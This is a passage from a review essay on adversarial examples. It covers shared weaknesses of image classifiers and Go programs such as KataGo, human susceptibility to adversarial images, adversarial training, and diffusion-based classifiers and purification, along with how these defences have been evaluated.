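In a further experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. They rebuilt each image so that it kept the features used by a network they had trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced networks that were much harder to fool, including networks with other architectures.

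Some adversarial examples do not work through useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer to other networks, and new networks could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that some adversarial examples are just bugs. They add that they never meant to blame the data alone, since perhaps only some architectures can learn the fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial bugs as blind spots of one particular set of weights. We can learn almost nothing about other networks from such bugs, so only the errors that transfer are evidence about deep networks in general.

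*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the fragile features help networks trained to predict labels but are much less useful to networks with other objectives, such as filling in missing parts of images. It also reports that networks trained on the rebuilt images mostly fail against stronger attacks. These results suggest that the fragile features are shortcuts for predicting labels, and that changing the training images is not enough to make networks robust.

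### A blind spot in Go

Programs that play the board game Go also share a weakness, which an attacker can exploit using only legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a convolutional network to suggest moves and estimate its chances of winning, and it searches possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

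Wang and colleagues trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

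The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the ring is lost. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot.

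Other programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but such a weak player should never beat either program. People have also used the trick successfully against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai.

All these programs probably used convolutional networks, so that architecture might have caused their shared errors. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might use local patterns to judge whether a group of stones is safe, a method that could fail for large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a program with a vision transformer instead. They trained it only on games against itself. They estimated that, with 32,768 visits per move, it played at the level of the best humans, and it won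 two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. A version of the original opponent that was trained further won 78% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits per move. The original opponent, which had never faced a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tested two defences that kept the convolutional network and changed its training. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to the program's practice games, and the new versions almost always beat the original opponent. For the second, the researchers trained another copy of KataGo against an opponent, trained the opponent to beat the improved copy, and repeated this for nine rounds. Newly trained opponents could still beat KataGo with either defence.

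| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the opponent's 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another new opponent beat the program that had gone through nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Yet most of the successful attacks still used rings, with small variations that a person would easily recognise, so the programs had learned to avoid particular ring attacks but not ring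 attacks in general.

These results rule out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid it. They suspect that self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, is the cause. A copy makes the same misjudgements, so it is unlikely to set a trap that exploits them. Image networks may share errors because they learned from the same photographs, whereas the transformer learned from its own games, generated by a method much like KataGo's.

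### Do people have the same weakness?

If people make the same errors under the same attack, the errors are not evidence that humans compute something networks cannot. This is hard to test because an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network but not how it affects a brain. Researchers therefore have to make images that fool networks and see whether they also fool people.

Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten convolutional networks at once, each of which received the images through a simulated retina. They showed each picture to people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. In the main test, they changed each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is noticeable but doesn't change what the picture shows. People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals.

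Any distortion might have that effect, so the researchers also turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. On average, people were more accurate with these versions, although the amount of distortion was the same. In another test, people chose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. They picked the label that the changes were designed to produce more often than chance. The changes therefore did more than make the pictures harder to see.

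With unlimited time, people could generally identify the images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may correct the first impression. They also point out that people might still be vulnerable to attacks designed for brains with feedback, though nobody knows how to make such attacks.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found an effect without such brief viewing. They showed people two altered copies of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. Changes this small can make a network confidently give the wrong label, but in people they produced only a slight preference in a forced choice, which is much weaker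 than seeing a cat that isn't there.

Evidence from stranger images is mixed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone reported that people and networks agreed on patterns of noise more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It dropped almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

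People seem to be sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but much less so. The size of the difference is uncertain because all the attacks on people have been indirect.

### How close have networks come to human accuracy?

The most successful defence for image classifiers changes the training objective. Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(x, y) on images x with labels y. Adversarial training lowers the average of

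max L(x + d, y)

where the maximum is over every change d that the attacker may make. In practice, the training program searches for a damaging change to each image, trains the network on the altered image with its correct label, and then repeats the search against the updated network.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple form of this method to reduce a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise left the error rate at 86% to 90%, so the network needed training specifically on damaging changes. Their attack took only one step. Later attacks are stronger because they take many small steps and recalculate the best direction after each one. Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the main public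 ranking.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a new record for adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, using a large convolutional network and 500 million training images, most of them synthetic. The network classified 93.68% of the ordinary test images correctly. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, accuracy fell to 73.71%. The previous record was 71.07%.

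To compare this with human accuracy, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. On average, they recognised about 64% of them. If people would also recognise every image the network got right, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. In 727 of the difficult images, the attack seemed to have removed the original object or replaced it with another. For example, one picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to people. The researchers also calculated scores without these 727 images.

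| | All altered images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The gap is about 17 percentage points either way. This is a rough estimate, because the three people were researchers on the project and nobody checked whether people would recognise every image the network did. The comparison also favours people, since the attack searched for only the network's weaknesses.

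Still, the invalid images show that some of the network's apparent errors were reasonable. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Guy Gaziv and colleagues that people are more easily fooled by images made by attacking a robust network than by those made by attacking an ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network's errors less frequent and more like human errors.

More computation alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images, it has the form

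L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The researchers estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90%, close to their estimate for people. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips that were leading models in 2024. This is a large extrapolation, and it applies only to one family of convolutional networks and one way of training them.

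More recent progress is hard to judge from RobustBench, the public ranking. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks ranked there on this test, none published after 2024.

### Which shared factor is responsible?

The evidence is strongest for the training objective. Adversarial training can change the objective while keeping the same architecture, photographs and learning algorithm. It turns a classifier that attackers can fool on almost every image into one that classifies most images correctly under attack.

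The data clearly matter too, because networks can learn fragile features only if the images contain them. But the rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues are weaker evidence for the role of data than they appear, because the researchers used an adversarially trained network to choose which features to keep. The new images therefore carried over some of the effects of a different training objective.

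Self-play in Go rewards a program for beating opponents like itself, just as ordinary image training rewards a classifier for labelling ordinary photographs correctly. Neither does much to prepare a network for someone who is looking for its mistakes. The shared errors therefore most likely come from an objective that rewards good performance on typical examples, combined with data on which fragile methods are enough to achieve it.

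The role of gradient descent is harder to assess because almost all the networks in these experiments learned by some form of it. Decision trees usually don't, and images made to fool networks can also fool trees, so gradient descent is probably not necessary for the weakness. It may still make the weakness harder to remove, as the failed attempts to train deep RBF networks suggest. A stronger test would be to train networks by a very different method and attack them just as hard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports robustness from one such method, oscillatory predictive learning.

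If so many networks make the same errors because they share an objective, those errors should not count as independent failures of the whole class. The gap in robustness between networks and humans that remains after adversarial training is more troubling for defenders of networks, because researchers have spent a decade trying to close it with larger networks, more images and better attacks to train on. Their results are good evidence that adversarial training cannot produce human-level robustness without large amounts of data and computation. They are much weaker evidence about networks that learn in other ways, since nearly all the leading attempts have used adversarial training.

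## Do generative networks resist adversarial examples?

A generative classifier models what whole images of each class look like, so it might be harder to fool than the discriminative classifiers that researchers have usually attacked. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, a good model of dogs should still give the picture a very low probability. The classifier could then keep the label "cat" or, if the image fits no class well, reject it.

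Generative networks might resist adversarial examples because such examples may lie far from the region that real images occupy. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) call this the "off-manifold" conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, a network has to model that region well enough to detect when an image lies outside it.

### How a diffusion model classifies

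A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. Many diffusion models also take a label as input, because knowing that a picture shows a cat makes it easier to tell which specks are noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use this to classify an image x:

1. Mix the image with random noise ε to get xₜ = √αₜ x + σₜ ε, where the time step t sets the amount of noise.
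2. Give the network the noisy image and one candidate label, such as "cat", and have it predict the noise.
3. Calculate the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.
4. Repeat this with many random noise patterns and amounts of noise, and take a weighted average of the errors, E(cat).
5. Do the same for every other label, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

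This works because the average error sets a lower limit on the probability of the image:

log p(x|y) ≥ −E(y) + C

The constant C is small enough to ignore. If the two sides are nearly equal and all classes are equally common, the probability of each label is proportional to e to the power −E(y), by Bayes' rule. For example, if there are only two labels and the errors are 5 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

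An ordinary classifier needs one pass through the network. The basic diffusion method, using 1,000 noisy copies of the image, needs 10,000 passes for ten labels and a million for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of passes by changing the last layer so that one pass predicts the noise for every label. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) says that the computation required still limits full tests on datasets such as ImageNet. The many passes also make weaknesses harder to find, because an attacker has to calculate gradients through all of them.

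### Early tests on digits and photographs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, reports the first attack on a generative network. They tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, an early generative network that could classify handwritten digits without a discriminative network on top. It misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of altered ones, a higher error rate than their discriminative network had on altered digits. They concluded that "the mere fact of being generative is not alone sufficient", but said another form of generative training might help.

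Later generative networks did much better on simple images. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues built one that set a record for classifying digits under attack, according to *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019). It was very slow, and its designers showed that it worked only on digits.

Li and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which learn to describe each image with a short list of hidden variables and to rebuild the image from them. These networks resisted attacks better than discriminative ones on digits and on small photographs showing only aeroplanes and frogs. The researchers chose this easy set of photographs partly because their fully generative networks classified less than half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They also built detectors that reject images with unusually low probability, and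 these caught many attacks. But in the main tests the attacker didn't know about the detectors.

Fetaya and colleagues tested stronger attacks on flow models, generative networks that can calculate p(x|y) exactly, and used the full set of CIFAR-10 photographs. The best model classified 99.3% of digits and 84.0% of photographs correctly. The attack had to produce the wrong label and get past a detector. It started from a real image of the wrong class and changed that image gradually to look more like the one under attack, without letting the label change or the probability fall too low. Within the permitted distance, this attack always succeeded on photographs but never on digits.

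To understand the difference, the researchers blended pairs of images from different classes. A blend of two digits looks like neither, and the model usually gave it a low probability, but it gave blended photographs a slightly higher probability on average than real ones. The detector rejected about 21% of real photographs but none of the blends, so an attacker could move from one class to another without triggering it.

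Fetaya and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a model for giving real images a high probability. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to shortens its description by at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3, while the whole description takes thousands. A model can therefore do well on this objective while almost ignoring the label. A flow model trained on this objective alone classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Adding a term that rewarded correct labels raised this to 83.2%.

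They then pasted digits onto backgrounds from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now gave blends a high probability, as it had with photographs. The classes were the same as before, so the problem came from the background detail, which the model had to learn even though it was irrelevant to the class.

### Why a nearly perfect model can still miss an attack

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a generative classifier can be as close to perfect as we like and still fail to detect adversarial examples. Their proof uses an artificial problem with two equally common classes, A and B. Each member of a class is a point in a space with many dimensions, just as an image can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values.

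- Almost all members of A lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1. A few lie inside the ball.
- Almost all members of B lie much further out, between 2 and 3 from the centre. Even fewer of them lie inside the ball.

A point inside the ball therefore probably belongs to A. The model describes class B perfectly, but it wrongly spreads the members of class A evenly over the ball and the shell. In three dimensions this would be a large error, because the ball takes up most of their combined volume. But in thousands of dimensions almost all the volume is in the shell, so the model is very nearly right.

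Suppose there are 3,072 dimensions, as many as there are numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and the shell is 0.01 thick. The ball's share of the volume is 1 / 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 1 in 19 trillion. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 members of A and 1 in a million members of B lie inside the ball. The true probability that a point in the ball belongs to A is then

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) ≈ 99%

But under the model, only 1 in 19 trillion members of A would be there, compared with 1 in a million members of B, so it labels the point B with near certainty.

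An attacker can take almost any member of A and move it inwards by 0.01 or less, so that the model confidently classifies it as B even though it still belongs to A. The model also gives the new point a higher overall probability than the old one, so a detector that looks for improbable inputs would not reject it. The attack works on almost half of all inputs, even though the model is wrong about the location of only 1 in 10,000 members of A.

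The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that every generative classifier is vulnerable. Fetaya and colleagues point out that their example depends on the geometry of the data rather than on how the model learns, and real images may not have that geometry.

Chen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that an optimal diffusion model would make a completely robust classifier under common kinds of attack. The two results are compatible because the earlier result concerns models that are almost perfect, while theirs concerns a perfect one. Their optimal model also has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images. Unlike real classifiers, which have not seen their test images in advance, it has in effect memorised the original of every picture an attacker might alter, and it classifies the altered picture by comparing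 it with the originals.

### Cleaning an image before another network classifies it

Engineers can also use a diffusion model to clean an image, then let an ordinary discriminative network classify the result. Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes but not the object, and the diffusion model then removes the noise.

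In this method, a discriminative network makes the final decision, so tests of it do not show how robust generative classifiers are. When Chen and colleagues attacked DiffPure, the diffusion model left traces of the attacker's changes in the image, which caused the classifier to mislabel it. The diffusion model never turned the image into one of a different class.

In the original tests, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. To attack well, a tester has to calculate how each pixel affects the final label by working backwards through every denoising step. This can take too much memory, so Nie and colleagues estimated these gradients with the adjoint method, a numerical shortcut.

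*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) showed that the shortcut had made the attacks too weak. Lee and Kim approximated the cleaning process with fewer denoising steps, so that they could calculate gradients directly, and used these to attack DiffPure. With the same type of attack, accuracy was 74.38% using the old gradients and 46.84% using the new ones. The type of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 63.60% even with the new gradients.

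Other teams reached almost the same figure. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites an estimate of 45.83% from *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival cleaning method. Because these results agree, about 46% is a fairly secure estimate of DiffPure's accuracy against an attacker who knows everything about the system except the random noise it will use.

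### How randomness hides weaknesses

DiffPure draws new noise each time it cleans an image. An attacker can calculate the best changes for one set of noise, but the system will use another.

Suppose an attacker can change two inputs by d₁ and d₂, each at most 0.1 in either direction, and needs to raise a score by 0.3 to change the label. The score rises by d₁ + 4d₂ with one noise sample and by d₁ − 4d₂ with another, equally likely sample.

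- If the attacker knows which noise the system will use, the score can always rise by 0.5, and the attack succeeds.
- If the attacker averages over both sets, d₂ cancels out and seems useless. Changing d₁ alone raises the score by 0.1, and the attack always fails.
- If the attacker guesses which set the system will use, the attack succeeds half the time.

The standard attack on random defences averages over many sets of noise, so it can miss weaknesses in the same way. Liu and Wei compared the direction of this attack with that of the best attack for the noise actually in use. The similarity was only 0.17 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and 0.08 without averaging.

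In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed this protection by telling the attacker what noise the system would use. They tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model.

| Noise that the attacker knows | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before cleaning | 45.41% |
| Noise added during cleaning | 35.25% |
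| All of it | 16.80% |

The 16.8% figure comes from a smaller, weaker version of DiffPure, so the figures of 70.64%, 46% and 16.8% can't be read as the history of a single defence. Liu and colleagues measured the original DiffPure's accuracy at 55.96%, or 48.93% under a longer attack, and the smaller version scored lower in both tests. Liu and Wei later ran the fixed-noise test on their own system. Its accuracy was 71.9% under a simple attack, 59.3% when the attacker averaged over noise, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise.

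Researchers disagree about whether fixing the noise is fair. An attacker rarely knows what random numbers a system will draw, and Liu and colleagues argue that this randomness gives real protection. When they attacked 128 known sets of noise at once, the classifier's loss rose much less than when they attacked only one, so there may be no single change to the input that works well against every set.

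The protection is weaker if the attacker can keep trying. If an altered image fools the system under 20% of possible noise draws, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten submissions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) also questions how much DiffPure owes to randomness. In its tests, DiffPure scored 88% with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. However, 88% is so far above the other estimates that the attack was probably weak, and a weak attack would reveal little of the vulnerability hidden by the noise.

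The 46% figure is more useful to someone who runs a system with fresh, secret noise and limits repeated attempts. The fixed-noise tests are better for finding out whether diffusion models can remove adversarial changes, because secret noise makes any system harder to attack, whatever the network has learned about images.

### What remains when the noise is fixed

A score of 16.8% is still an improvement, because the same classifier scored 0% under attack without cleaning. Liu and Wei set out to explain this improvement.

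The obvious explanation is that cleaning brings an altered image back towards the original. In fact it does the opposite. In one test on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from about 1.1 before cleaning to 3.6 afterwards. But when the noise is fixed, cleaning moves the original and the altered image to almost the same place. Liu and Wei measure this with a compression rate:

compression rate = ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ / ‖d‖

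Here f is the cleaning process, d is a small change to the image, and ‖ ‖ means length. If the rate is 0.25, two nearby images differ a quarter as much after cleaning, so an attacker needs a change about four times as large to have the same effect on the classifier.

If this explanation is right, we should be able to predict a system's accuracy without attacking it. Liu and Wei measured how large a change was needed to fool the classifier on each image without cleaning. They then assumed that cleaning would shrink every attack by the compression rate, and calculated how many images the classifier should still get right. They compared three versions of the cleaning process.

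| Compression rate | Predicted accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are a little too high where compression is strongest, but they are fairly close and in the right order. The compression probably occurs because a diffusion model has learned to move unrealistic images towards realistic ones. This shrinks most of the changes that make an image less realistic, while largely preserving the differences between realistic images. So a model of real images does help against attacks, as originally hoped, but much less than the first tests suggested.

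Compression doesn't help if the cleaned image is hard to recognise. In tests by Liu and colleagues, cleaning reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.12% to 85.94%. They improved the cleaning by training the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes as well as random noise, which raised DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 55.96% to 62.11%. Including attacks in the training objective also helps discriminative networks.

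### Attacks on diffusion classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested a diffusion model as a classifier. Because real diffusion models fall short of the ideal one in their theorem, the researchers added a step that first adjusts each image to make it more probable under the model. The resulting classifier got 75.67% of CIFAR-10 images right under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, 4.77 percentage points better than the best adversarially trained network at the time.

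The diffusion classifier outperformed the adversarially trained networks by over 30 points on kinds of attack that those networks had not been trained on. This may be the more important result, because adversarial training mostly protects a network against the kind of change used in its training, and the diffusion classifier had not been trained on any attacks.

Chen and colleagues used adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence. They calculated exact gradients and found that these varied very little with the noise, so randomness was probably not hiding much vulnerability. But they chose the attacks on their own classifier. DiffPure's designers had also believed their attacks were strong, and other testers then lowered its measured accuracy by about 24 points. The 75.67% should therefore count as provisional.

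The score of Chen and colleagues' classifier is also hard to compare with the record of 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues set with adversarial training, because the classifier adjusts the image. Huang and colleagues explain that the RobustBench ranking excludes defences that adjust the image or rely on randomness at test time, because adaptive attacks have often broken them. Even if the classifier's score is accurate, it is well below the estimate of about 90% for people.

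*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) uses less computation by training a small classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, and reports good robustness without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found that this classifier's accuracy dropped substantially when the attacker averaged over the random noise. In their own tests with fixed noise, a classifier built on diffusion features withstood very small changes better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to compete with the best defences.

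### Using diffusion models to train other classifiers

The best discriminative defences already depend on generative networks, because diffusion models produce most of their training images. Huang and colleagues added a second use. During adversarial training, the classifier receives an altered image, and a diffusion model receives the original with a little random noise. The training program then minimises

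adversarial training loss − λ × similarity

where the similarity is between the internal features of the two networks and λ sets how much it counts. The classifier is thus rewarded for representing an attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original. After training, the diffusion model is no longer needed, so classifying an image costs no more than before.

Accuracy under attack rose from 71.31% to 72.03% on CIFAR-10, which is below Bartoldson and colleagues' record. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 out of 255, it rose from 54.34% to 56.42%. Accuracy on ordinary images also improved.

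To test whether the generative objective was responsible for the benefit, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network that had the same wiring and also trained on noisy images, but learned to classify them instead of predicting the noise. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 64.09% when it imitated the diffusion model's features, 63.35% when it had no features to imitate, and 62.62% when it imitated the discriminative network's features. The benefit therefore came from the generative objective rather than from the wiring or the noise. But it was less than one percentage point, and the classifier was itself a discriminative network that still needed adversarial training.

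## Do generative networks judge images more as humans do?

Researchers have also compared generative and discriminative networks with people on images that, unlike adversarial examples, were not designed to make a particular network fail, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Most of these comparisons use two measures. Shape bias reflects which features an observer relies on, and error consistency reflects whether two observers make mistakes on the same images.

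### Shape bias

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. Its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

Shape bias is a simple proportion:

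shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network labels 100 such pictures, and its labels match the shape in 40, the texture in 10 and neither in 50. Its shape bias is 40 / 50, or 80%. A network whose labels match the shape in four pictures, the texture in one and neither in 95 has the same shape bias, although it recognises almost nothing. Shape bias is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

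People have an average shape bias of 96%. The low figures for ordinary classifiers come partly from their training data. When Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it learned to rely on shape.

### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. To detect this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared observers image by image with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

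κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a network gets 70 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the images. If they are both right on 62 images and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.74, and κ is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

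*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of this number. For two equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.32 is what we would expect if one copied the other's successes and failures on 32% of the images and was independent on the rest. If their accuracies differ, the highest possible κ is below 1. The network in the example could score at most 0.74, even if it failed on every image that the person got wrong. A network that makes no mistakes always scores zero.

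In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that 16 convolutional networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. On line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the networks' agreement with people was close to zero. A recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Three image generators as classifiers

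In 2023, a generative network set records on both measures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, so the researchers chose the label that best helped the model remove noise from the image. The third, Parti, builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, and can calculate the image's probability directly.

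They used 17 sets of altered images. In earlier experiments, 90 people had seen these images for a fifth of a second each and chosen one of 16 labels for each.

| Network | Type | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | Generative | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
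| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | Discriminative | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, which matches images with captions | Discriminative | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Discriminative | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

None of the generators had been trained to classify images, which makes their accuracy impressive. But all three did considerably worse than people on rotated pictures, and Imagen also did poorly when only fine detail was left. The comparison of shape bias depends partly on how the labels are worded. CLIP's 57% came from averaging over 80 phrasings of each label. With the single phrasing given to the generators, its shape bias was 80%, though its accuracy fell to 55%.

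Jaini and colleagues also tested the generators on visual illusions. When they prompted the generators to redraw the duck-rabbit picture as a duck or as a rabbit, each animal faced the way people see it. This is suggestive, but they judged the results by eye and show only four pictures.

They suspected that noise partly caused the high shape bias, because it hides texture more than outlines. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 to classify photographs with similar noise. When the test images were noisy too, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy on altered images fell from 56% to 43%, and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18. So a network can learn to rely on shape without a generative objective, and relying on shape doesn't necessarily make its mistakes more human.

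### Blurring the input of a discriminative network

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation for Imagen's results. The version of Imagen in the comparison accepts only images of 64 by 64 pixels, so Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every picture to that size. Classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 12 times as many pixels. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, including much of the texture, but keeps the overall shapes.

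Wolff and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, without changing its weights. They either shrank the test images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken images | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
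| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

We don't need the generative objective to explain Imagen's record agreement with people. The record seemed to be evidence for that objective because it was the most obvious difference between Imagen and the networks it beat, but Imagen had also received coarser images. A discriminative network that received equally coarse images agreed with people better than Imagen did. The generative objective may still have some effect, but we can't tell from Imagen's scores.

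Blurring probably helps because people lose fine detail too, first in the optics of the eye and then in early visual processing. They lose more when a picture appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues estimated what people can detect in a fifth of a second, and found that the blur that best matched this estimate also gave the highest error consistency. The experiment illustrates Firestone's advice to give networks human limits before comparing them with people.

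Error consistency depends on accuracy, but blurring probably didn't help OpenCLIP only by lowering its accuracy to the human level. Imagen was almost exactly as accurate as people, yet its error consistency was only 0.31. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy fell sharply and error consistency was low. Blurring also helped most of the other networks they tested, including some trained only on labelled photographs.

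Image size can't explain the results for the other two generators. Stable Diffusion and Parti received larger images, of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels respectively, yet they relied on shape much as people do, with a shape bias over 90%. Their error consistency with people was no higher than that of the best discriminative networks.

Imagen's lead in error consistency was weak evidence in any case. Klein and colleagues re-examined the same tests and found that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but many reported differences between networks are not statistically significant. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for a pair of observers can be 0.2 wide. Averaging over many people and kinds of image gives a more precise figure, but a difference of 0.03 between two networks is still hard to interpret.

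### Changing only the objective

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained one architecture with different objectives, which avoided the problem of image size and differences in data and wiring. They used energy-based models, which assign a number called an energy to every combination of image and label. The lower the energy, the more probable the combination.

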